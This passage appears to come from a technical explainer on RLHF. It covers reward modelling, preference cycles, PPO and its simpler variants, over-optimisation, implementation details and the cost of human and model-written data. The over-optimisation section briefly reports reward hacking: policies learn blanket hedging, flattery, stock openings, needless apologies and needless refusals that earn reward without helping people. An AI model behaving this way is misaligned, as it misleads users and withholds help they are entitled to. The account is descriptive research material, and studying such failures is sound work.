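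A single score can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. When all pairs are equally common, this means ranking them by their average share of the vote against the other answers. Suppose 60% of people rank the three answers as Ana does and 40% as Ben does. The brief answer beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. The story gets 40% against the brief answer but 100% against the detailed account, an average of 70%, so it receives the highest score. Whether this is a mistake is debatable, since nobody ranks the story last and 40% of people rank the brief answer last. Still, the policy will learn to favour the story even though most people prefer the brief answer.

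Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, a score can match all the majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They simulated populations with random proportions of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of these populations had cyclic majority preferences. They also prove that when three or more annotators rank *n* answers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as *n* grows.

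The last result is weaker evidence against reward models than it sounds. The proof assumes that annotators draw their rankings at random, either with all rankings equally likely or by choosing answers one after another with probabilities proportional to fixed weights $\lambda$. Under the second assumption, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is $\lambda_i / (\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r = \log \lambda$, so a single score per answer describes the population's preferences perfectly. Cycles arise because majorities in a small panel are noisy, and a large enough panel would remove the cycles unless answers were exactly tied. Stable disagreement like that between Ana, Ben and Chloe is more troubling, and measuring how common it is requires data from real annotators.

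Developers can avoid the problem by training a network that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. This network can represent a cycle, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation needed to rank *K* answers this way grows with the square of *K*. The approach also doesn't determine what the policy should do when every answer loses to another. One proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy whose answers no other policy can beat on average. In the example, that policy would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

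### More pairs or better pairs

The best evidence on how much data a reward model needs comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team gathered 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after two phases of curation. In the first, annotators checked a small set of pairs by hand, and language models labelled more pairs using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The team then trained a reward model on the results, found where it still made mistakes, and collected more pairs of that kind. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second phase, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions without human help.

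In an experiment on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over a reward model trained on the small initial dataset. With curated pairs, performance kept rising as the dataset grew. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. LIMA reported a similar result for demonstrations, where filtering helped more than adding examples of the same kind.

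Much of the benefit came from human judgment. In one round of the first phase, human curation raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while curation by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Today's models might do better, since the test used models from 2025 or earlier and Liu, Zeng and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest ones at scale.

The guidance and tools annotators had mattered just as much. The starting score was 71.0. It rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had guidelines for each example, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models, for example to check facts or run code. Choosing well between two answers can take research, though it may still be easier than writing one.

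Liu, Zeng and colleagues also reversed the labels on the pairs they had discarded. Adding the relabeled pairs to the training data raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the labels should not have helped if the originals were random, so many of them were probably wrong. However, the filters had rejected these pairs partly because their labels contradicted existing reward models, and the team did not check the reversed labels in detail.

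Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained all these models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. When they tested modified losses on 27-billion-parameter reward models built on Google's Gemma 2, every one did worse on average than the original, though they caution that this may not hold for other models. The benchmarks mostly treat one answer in each pair as the right choice, so they can't measure how a reward model handles reasonable disagreement between people. The results therefore don't settle whether cyclic preferences matter in practice. The annotation guidelines also specified which qualities to look for in each answer, which the researchers acknowledge makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. Some of the improvement from curation may therefore come from removing disagreement between people, not from correcting mistakes.

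## Stage three: reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last stage of RLHF, the policy learns from the text it generates, including its mistakes. If it wrongly writes "Some Mars rocks", a low score from the reward model directly discourages it from writing "Mars", while a demonstration can do so only indirectly.

### One pass through the loop

Each pass has six steps:

1. The software draws a prompt that has no human label.
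2. The policy generates an answer.
3. The reward model gives the finished answer one score.
4. The software subtracts a penalty that depends on how much more probable the answer is under the policy than under the reference model.
5. It estimates how much better the result is than expected. This difference is the advantage.
6. It raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

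Ouyang and colleagues generated 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512, or about eight answers for each of their 31,000 prompts.

After step 4, an answer's reward is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. InstructGPT used 0.02. If the policy has made every token of a 200-token answer 10% more probable than it was under the reference model, the logarithm is about 19 and the penalty about 0.38. An answer that has become less probable earns a small bonus instead. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence from policy to reference model.

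### The objective and its optimum

The loop therefore tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues take from the literature on how people choose between options:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y')/\beta\big)}$$

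Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better answer has weight $e^{2} = 7.39$ and the worse one $e^0 = 1$, so the best policy gives the better answer $7.39/8.39 = 88\%$ of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better answer's weight is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the best policy gives it nearly 100% of the time.

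The best policy gives the worse answer 12% of the time because always giving the better one would raise the penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always gave the better answer would get a reward of 1 minus a penalty of $0.5 \times 0.69$, for a total of 0.65. The 88% policy gets 0.88 minus $0.5 \times 0.33$, for a total of 0.72.

In the formula, an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability at any reward, and one with a tiny probability becomes common only if its reward is large. Stage three therefore mostly changes how often the policy gives answers that the SFT model could already produce.

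Developers can't simply apply the formula, because the sum in the denominator runs over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by sampling instead. (DPO uses the same formula to train on comparisons directly.)

### How PPO turns a score into an update

The basic update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. This is the SFT update, applied to an answer that the policy wrote and multiplied by $A$. If "Moon" had a probability of 0.25, SFT would push its score up with a strength of 0.75. With an advantage of 0.4, reinforcement learning pushes it up with a strength of 0.3, and with an advantage of −0.4 it pushes it down by the same amount.

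Computing the advantage requires an estimate of the expected reward. Without one, if a policy's answers all scored between 5 and 6, training would reinforce every answer it sampled. PPO gets this estimate from the value model, which at each token predicts the final reward. Training adjusts the value model to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

Suppose the policy writes "Some Moon rocks" and receives a reward of 1.0 at the end. The table below omits the per-token KL penalty for simplicity and uses invented predictions.

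| Token | Prediction before the token | Prediction after it, or final reward | Advantage with λ = 0 | Advantage with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moon | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| rocks | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With $\lambda = 0$, a token gets credit only for the change in prediction that it caused, so "Moon" gets the most. This credit is precise if the value model is right but misleading otherwise. With $\lambda = 1$, a token gets credit for the difference between the final reward and the prediction made just before that token. This relies less on the value model, but each token's credit then depends on all the tokens sampled after it. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual method in PPO, adds later changes in prediction to the token's own, multiplying each successive change by a further factor of $\lambda$. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 therefore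 give compromises between the two.

PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Generating answers is slow, so developers usually take several steps on each batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

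and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. With InstructGPT's $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token that had probability 0.25 and a positive advantage stops receiving updates once its probability exceeds 0.30. With a negative advantage, the updates stop below 0.20. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the update still applies in full, as Lambert shows case by case.

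Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but relative to different models. The clipped ratio compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so the baseline resets with every batch. The KL penalty compares the policy with the fixed reference model, so it limits total drift.

PPO therefore needs four networks:

| Network | Starting point in InstructGPT | Does training change it? | What it provides |
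|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | Answers |
| Reference model | The same SFT model | No | Probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Result of stage two | No | One score per finished answer |
| Value model | Reward model | Yes | A prediction at each token |

### The pretraining mix

InstructGPT's first runs with PPO made the model worse at some standard benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective, $\gamma \, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$, averaged over text $x$ from GPT-3's pretraining data. Each update then combined a PPO step with ordinary next-token training. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as answers and set $\gamma$ to 27.8. They called the resulting "PPO-ptx" models InstructGPT.

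These results are for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires steps such as counting or comparing numbers. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with worked examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, without examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
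| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining mix fully repaired the loss on SQuADv2 when the prompt included examples, but only part of it otherwise, and very little of the loss on DROP. Most of the DROP loss is already there in the SFT model, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. (The columns aren't quite successive steps, since the PPO models started from a different SFT model.)

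Increasing the KL penalty, which seems like a simpler remedy, did not remove the losses and considerably lowered the reward. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the default, and using GPT-3 itself as the reference. A likely reason is that the penalty only measures drift on the policy's answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term directly trains the model on other kinds of text.

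The mix also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Automatic graders judged 75% of the large PPO model's answers true and informative, compared with 69% of the PPO-ptx model's. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figure fell from 52% to 29%, barely above the SFT model's 27%. The contractors' overall preferences changed little.

### What REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO remove

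REINFORCE, which long predates language models, uses the basic update without a value model or clipping. It treats the whole answer as one action, so every token gets the same advantage. The expected reward can be a running average of the rewards for all answers so far. This reduces the noise but doesn't account for some prompts being harder than others.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) solves this by sampling *K* answers to the same prompt and comparing each with the average of the others:

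$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers about the Moon landing, with these rewards after the KL penalty:

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronauts and their rocks | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A story about a footprint | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Saturn V and its dates | 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| A list of other questions | 0.0 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

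Leaving the answer's own reward out of the expected value keeps the update correct on average, because the expected value then doesn't depend on the answer being judged.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, also samples a group of answers and drops the value model. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio, usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, and computes the advantage as

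$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

With the four rewards above as raw scores, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Lambert notes that if GRPO skips dividing by the standard deviation, its advantages are the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

The division has a drawback with reward models. If the four scores were 0.66, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.54, the gap between best and worst would be 0.12 instead of 1.2, but GRPO would compute exactly the same advantages and update the model just as strongly. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 77% of annotators would prefer the best answer to the worst in the original group, but only 53% would in the new one. The same property can help when a program checks answers to hard mathematical problems, because one correct answer among many failures gets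 a large advantage.

### Does fine-tuning need PPO's caution?

Researchers developed PPO for policies that start from random parameters, where one bad update can ruin a training run. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fine-tuned language model is much easier to train because it already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, which makes updates less noisy. The reward also arrives only at the end of the answer, so predicting it at every token helps little.

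They found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it slightly improved the reward. The reward also fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 towards 0, which suggests that relying on the value model hurt more than the reduction in noise helped.

They then compared complete methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 judged each model's output against a reference summary or the answer annotators preferred. In the table, "policy gradient" keeps the value model but drops clipping and sets $\lambda$ to 1.

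| Method | Win rate, summaries (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Llama) | Average tokens, dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| Policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |

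The PPO row is hard to take at face value because an average of 16.5 tokens is very short for a reply to a request for help. The Llama run probably failed in a way that better tuning could have prevented. The smaller differences are more informative. Moving from policy gradient to REINFORCE, which drops the value model, added only 0.3 to 3.0 points, while sampling several answers per prompt usually added more. The value model may therefore do little harm once $\lambda$ is 1, but it seems to offer little benefit for the memory it uses.

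The argument also assumes that the answers come from a recent version of the policy. Lambert describes newer systems that generate answers on some chips while updating the policy on others, partly because reasoning models can write 100,000 tokens or more per answer. The policy may have changed several times before an answer is used for training, which moves the ratios further from 1. Several recent algorithms keep some form of clipping for this reason. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, and CISPO limits each token's weight but still lets the token contribute to the update. Fine-tuning may not need PPO's particular safeguards, but it needs some protection when the answers are out of date.

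### When a higher reward stops meaning better answers

The characteristic failure of this stage is over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while people's ratings level off and then fall. It differs from overfitting because the policy gets better at earning reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what people want.

InstructGPT is a mild example. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. Lambert lists other common signs, including long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, stock openings such as "Certainly!", needless apologies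 and flattery. He also lists needless refusals, but cautions that data guidelines and system prompts contribute to those too.

The objective itself reduces the variety of answers, even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and score 1.0 and 0.9, annotators would prefer the first only about 52% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.02$ the optimal policy gives it 99.3% of the time. Training normally stops well short of this optimum but still moves the policy toward it.

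#### The 2022 measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

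The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The second formula is for best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty weight. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it would peak at a divergence of about 7.4 and return to its starting level at about 55.

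Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers that score 2 points higher on the proxy then raises the true score by 1 point on average, and the other point is noise. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as the proxy increasingly overrating some features as the policy moves into unfamiliar text.

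Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but over-optimised about as much as a small one. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. Ahmadian and colleagues consider the penalty crucial because answers lose coherence without it. Both views can hold if a run without the penalty stops early enough.

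#### What later work adds

Over-optimisation also occurs without reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting the objective for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that long answers are only a symptom of it.

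Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

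$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the logarithm is fairly simple. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. The best of *N* normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average, and comparisons reveal nothing about answers they don't include.

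If 600 of the compared answers are relevant to a prompt, the logarithm is about 6.4, and allowing a divergence above 6.4 can't raise the limit. Increasing the number of relevant answers from 1,000 to a million doubles the logarithm but raises the limit by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, including with noisy labels. But the gold standard was again a model, and they optimised by best-of-*n* sampling and by reweighting the reference model's answers, not with PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement, so the numerical budget probably doesn't carry over to PPO. The advice to allow more drift only with more data still seems sound. Aouad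 and colleagues also cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which combining several reward models, or lowering uncertain scores, reduced the damage.

### Implementation details that make or break a run

PPO has a reputation for being hard to reproduce, but *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the summarisation results of Stiennon and colleagues with several sizes of the open model Pythia and documented the implementation choices involved. Open-source tools still differ widely in these choices, and Lambert identifies several that affect whether training works.

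Developers cap the length of answers to save computation, so some answers stop mid-sentence. A reward model trained on complete answers gives unpredictable scores to these unfinished ones, and the policy may learn from the noise. To avoid this, developers can score only answers that finish with the end marker and give all others a fixed penalty.

How the value model is initialized can also have a large effect. OpenAI initialized it from the reward model, which already predicts scores. Others use the SFT model with a new, random last layer, which has to learn to predict rewards while the policy is already using its estimates. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to have mean zero and variance one, which keeps the size of the updates stable as rewards change.

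A less obvious choice is how to average the loss over tokens. If the software averages within each answer first, a token in a four-token answer gets a weight of 1/4 and a token in a seven-token answer gets 1/7. When both answers are bad, training lowers the probability of each token less in the longer answer, so the policy may drift towards long bad answers even if the reward model's scores don't depend on length. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch gives each token the same weight, but long answers then have more influence on the overall update.

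## What human data costs and how to divide a budget

The third stage of RLHF uses prompts without human labels, so most of the human work goes into the demonstrations and comparisons of the first two stages. Researchers disagree about which costs more. Sun and van der Schaar say comparisons cost more because annotators should ideally keep judging new answers as the model changes. Zeng and colleagues say demonstrations are typically more expensive to obtain. Both can be right, since the first claim is about repeated collection and the second seems to be about the price of each item.

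### Time and price per item

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 trained annotators took an average of 56 to 57 seconds per judgment, excluding long pauses, to compare chatbot answers in conversations of three to five turns. Harder material takes much longer. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question.

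Typing a 200-word answer at 40 words a minute takes five minutes, not counting thought or research. A demonstration for an ordinary prompt therefore probably takes several times as long as a comparison. Writing one also takes more skill, though the difference should be smaller for tasks such as a difficult diagnosis, where checking an answer takes nearly as much expertise as writing it.

Prices are harder to find than times, partly because leading developers rarely disclose what they pay. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a price for each kind of data. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates the price of a comparison from the cost of a crowdworker project. Lambert gives figures from experience, as do Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2.

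| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a small trained team | $0.10 to $0.70 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025 |
| Comparison through Google Cloud's annotation service | $0.67 | A 2024 paper cited by Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Comparison by crowdworkers | $1.30 to $1.55 | *Human or Synthetic?*, from 2022 costs |
| Comparison bought commercially | $1 to more than $10 | Lambert, 2026 |
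| Written demonstration | $0.50 to $1.00 | A 2021 paper cited by Raghavendra and colleagues |

The price for demonstrations is the least reliable of these because it comes from a paper about building benchmarks, where an example can be much shorter than a chatbot's answer. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a human demonstration costs between one and two times as much as a comparison, but their own figures give a range of 0.75 to 1.5, so a demonstration can be cheaper than a comparison.

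Expert demonstrations must cost far more, though public prices are scarce. If a doctor charges $100 an hour and takes 30 minutes to write an answer but six minutes to compare two, the demonstration costs $50 and the comparison $10. These figures are invented, but they show why Zeng and colleagues' claim is plausible for specialist work.

The two kinds of data also have different weaknesses. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so a developer needs many comparisons or several opinions on each. Demonstrations don't involve close calls between responses, but any mistake in one becomes part of the text the model learns to imitate. Checking a demonstration requires another person who knows the subject.

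Annotators can also provide more than one comparison at a time. In the study of difficult questions, they marked the passages they liked and disliked, and a language model rewrote the disliked ones, so that the original and rewritten answers formed new pairs. This took 455 seconds and produced an average of 10.4 pairs, compared with 419 seconds for one pair. A price per pair is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the pairs were produced.

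### What repeated collection adds

A team that buys all its comparisons at once pays roughly the price per comparison times the number of comparisons. Splitting the same number into several batches needn't cost more. The cost rises when old comparisons lose their value and the team has to replace them.

At $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, 10,000 of each cost $10,000 and $6,700. If the team replaces all the comparisons once, their total cost rises to $13,400, more than that of the demonstrations. At the doctor's prices of $50 and $10, the team would have to collect the full set of comparisons five times to match the cost of the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar's argument is therefore strongest for ordinary tasks, where the two prices are close.

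According to Lambert, a smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, that buys between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons. Teams usually throw out more of the early batches than of later ones, while they and the vendor work out what the team wants. If a quarter of the data is unusable, a price of $1 per comparison comes to $1.33 per usable comparison.

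Scheduling also adds to the cost. Vendors often need weeks of notice for mathematics and coding work, and the buyer needs working training and evaluation software before the first batch arrives. A delay can leave a team collecting judgments of a model it no longer wants to improve. Lambert says buying demonstrations involves less time pressure because they don't have to come from the current model. By comparison, Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

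### Dividing a fixed number of examples

*Balancing the Budget* tests how much of a budget should go to each kind of data. Raghavendra and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and repeated the experiments on smaller versions. They trained for four tasks separately:

- summarising Reddit posts
- giving helpful answers
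- following precise instructions
- solving grade-school mathematics problems

Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each budget, and comparisons made up the rest. Training used SFT on the demonstrations, then DPO on the comparisons. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers against reference answers, and automatic tests scored the other two tasks.

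Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, giving a larger share to comparisons usually worked best. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. The general pattern also held for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that can learn from answers marked individually as good or bad.

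Small models trained only on comparisons improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at writing summaries and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. Replacing 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons with demonstrations raised performance on mathematics by 15 to 20%.

One problem shows what those demonstrations contributed. Two pairs of heels cost $33 and $66, which together is $5 less than a pair of boots. The untrained model answered "$200" with no working. After 10,000 comparisons, it wrote numbered steps but soon began repeating the same line. After 1,000 demonstrations, it set out the problem properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and answered $94. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it got the correct answer, $104.

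Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to DPO's penalty for departing from the reference model. If the reference model rarely reasons in steps, the penalty discourages step-by-step answers. Training on a few demonstrations first produces a reference model that already writes them. Weakening the penalty improved the results slightly, which fits this explanation. But even the best mixture did only modestly better on mathematics than demonstrations alone.

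They also varied the relative price of the two kinds of data for mathematics and instruction following with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Demonstrations ranged from ten times the price of comparisons to a fifth of it. At most prices, it was best to buy some demonstrations and then spend more on comparisons. Spending mainly on demonstrations made sense only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper.

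Some of the data don't fully separate demonstrations from comparisons. The helpfulness demonstrations were the highest-rated answers in an existing dataset, so choosing them required judgments of quality. In mathematics, the answers to compare came from a Llama model that had learned from 1,000 demonstrations, so even runs that used only comparisons benefited indirectly from demonstrations their budget didn't include.

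The experiments also used DPO and KTO instead of full RLHF, and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The researchers collected each set of comparisons once, so they didn't test whether fresh comparisons are worth paying for. But comparisons of other models' answers still helped, which suggests that a developer can get some of the benefit without continual annotation.

### Spending $10,000

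The table shows what these mixtures would cost a developer who already has the prompts, at the prices cited in *Balancing the Budget*, which are $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison.

| Plan | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10,000 | 0 |
| Comparisons only | 0 | 14,925 |
| A quarter of the money on demonstrations | 2,500 | 11,194 |

The experiments support the third plan, at least for tasks and models like those tested. If the developer expects to collect comparisons twice, the same budget covers only 5,597 per round. A developer who can't afford a second round might reasonably buy more demonstrations, which remain useful for the next model.

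At the doctor's prices, $10,000 buys 200 demonstrations or 1,000 comparisons. For an untuned model, the demonstrations look like the better purchase because comparisons alone helped little at this scale. Many developers now start from an open model that has already been fine-tuned. For them, the comparisons may be more useful because the model can already give answers worth comparing.

### Letting models write the data

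Language models have made both kinds of data much cheaper. In February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for GPT-4o to write a demonstration for a mathematics problem and $0.0011 for it to judge a comparison. At those prices, the third plan in the table would cost about $18 instead of $10,000. *Human or Synthetic?* estimates that a comparison costs one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation, including generating the answers. That is roughly a hundredth of its estimate for human data.

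How much a model saves over human annotators depends on which model it is and how much text it processes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a TikTok comment for hate speech cost 8.3 cents when a person did it and about 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2. But *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36 per example if it used 10,000 tokens. The researchers paid crowdworkers £0.41 for three annotations of the same example. Both tasks were classification, but a judge model that reasons at length while comparing two long answers could be similarly expensive.

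Cheaper labels are sometimes worse. Liu, Zeng and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals. They separated objective questions, such as which answer is factually correct, from subjective ones.

| Who supplied the new label | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
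| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Guessing would match half the labels, so 63% is poor. The combined methods did best, but the test is somewhat biased towards them because the original annotators also used language models and search engines. Human guidance also helped in a separate experiment, where a reward model averaged 79.0 with it and 74.2 without it after eight rounds of selecting data. Newer models may well do better in both tests.

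Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest spending part of a budget on human labels and using them to guide cheaper ones. Their worked example assumes $0.50 for a human-checked pair, $0.05 for a pair labelled by guided models and $0.01 for a pair filtered automatically. A $50,000 budget would buy 100,000 human-checked pairs. Spending half on those, a quarter on guided labels and a quarter on filtering would instead buy 50,000, 250,000 and 1.25 million pairs. (The split in their paper costs more than $50,000, because 500,000 guided labels would use up the second half of the budget before any filtering.)

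Models have largely replaced humans in writing demonstrations, but Lambert describes their role in labeling comparisons as less settled. Academic studies often find that model labels work about as well as human ones, yet leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with model labels and expects larger operations to add human ones later.

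Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Paying more people to label each comparison can reduce the noise. If nine annotators independently choose the better answer 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Asking one model nine times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. Models also tend to rate their own answers above those of other models, and a reward model trained on their labels can learn that bias. Using several models should help, except where they share a bias.

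Model-written demonstrations pass on the style and mistakes of the model that wrote them. Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also reduce the variety of its answers, though Lambert says that filtering the data, using several source models and including some human data largely prevent this. The low price of model-written data also leaves out what the developer spent on human data to make the model a good writer or judge.

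A general-purpose judge may also fail to represent the people whose preferences matter. He and colleagues gave models examples of one annotator's past decisions and asked them to predict new ones. This improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge without such examples. Spoken explanations of the decisions helped most, but recording one took about five minutes, far longer than making the judgment.

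### When data can't leave the organisation

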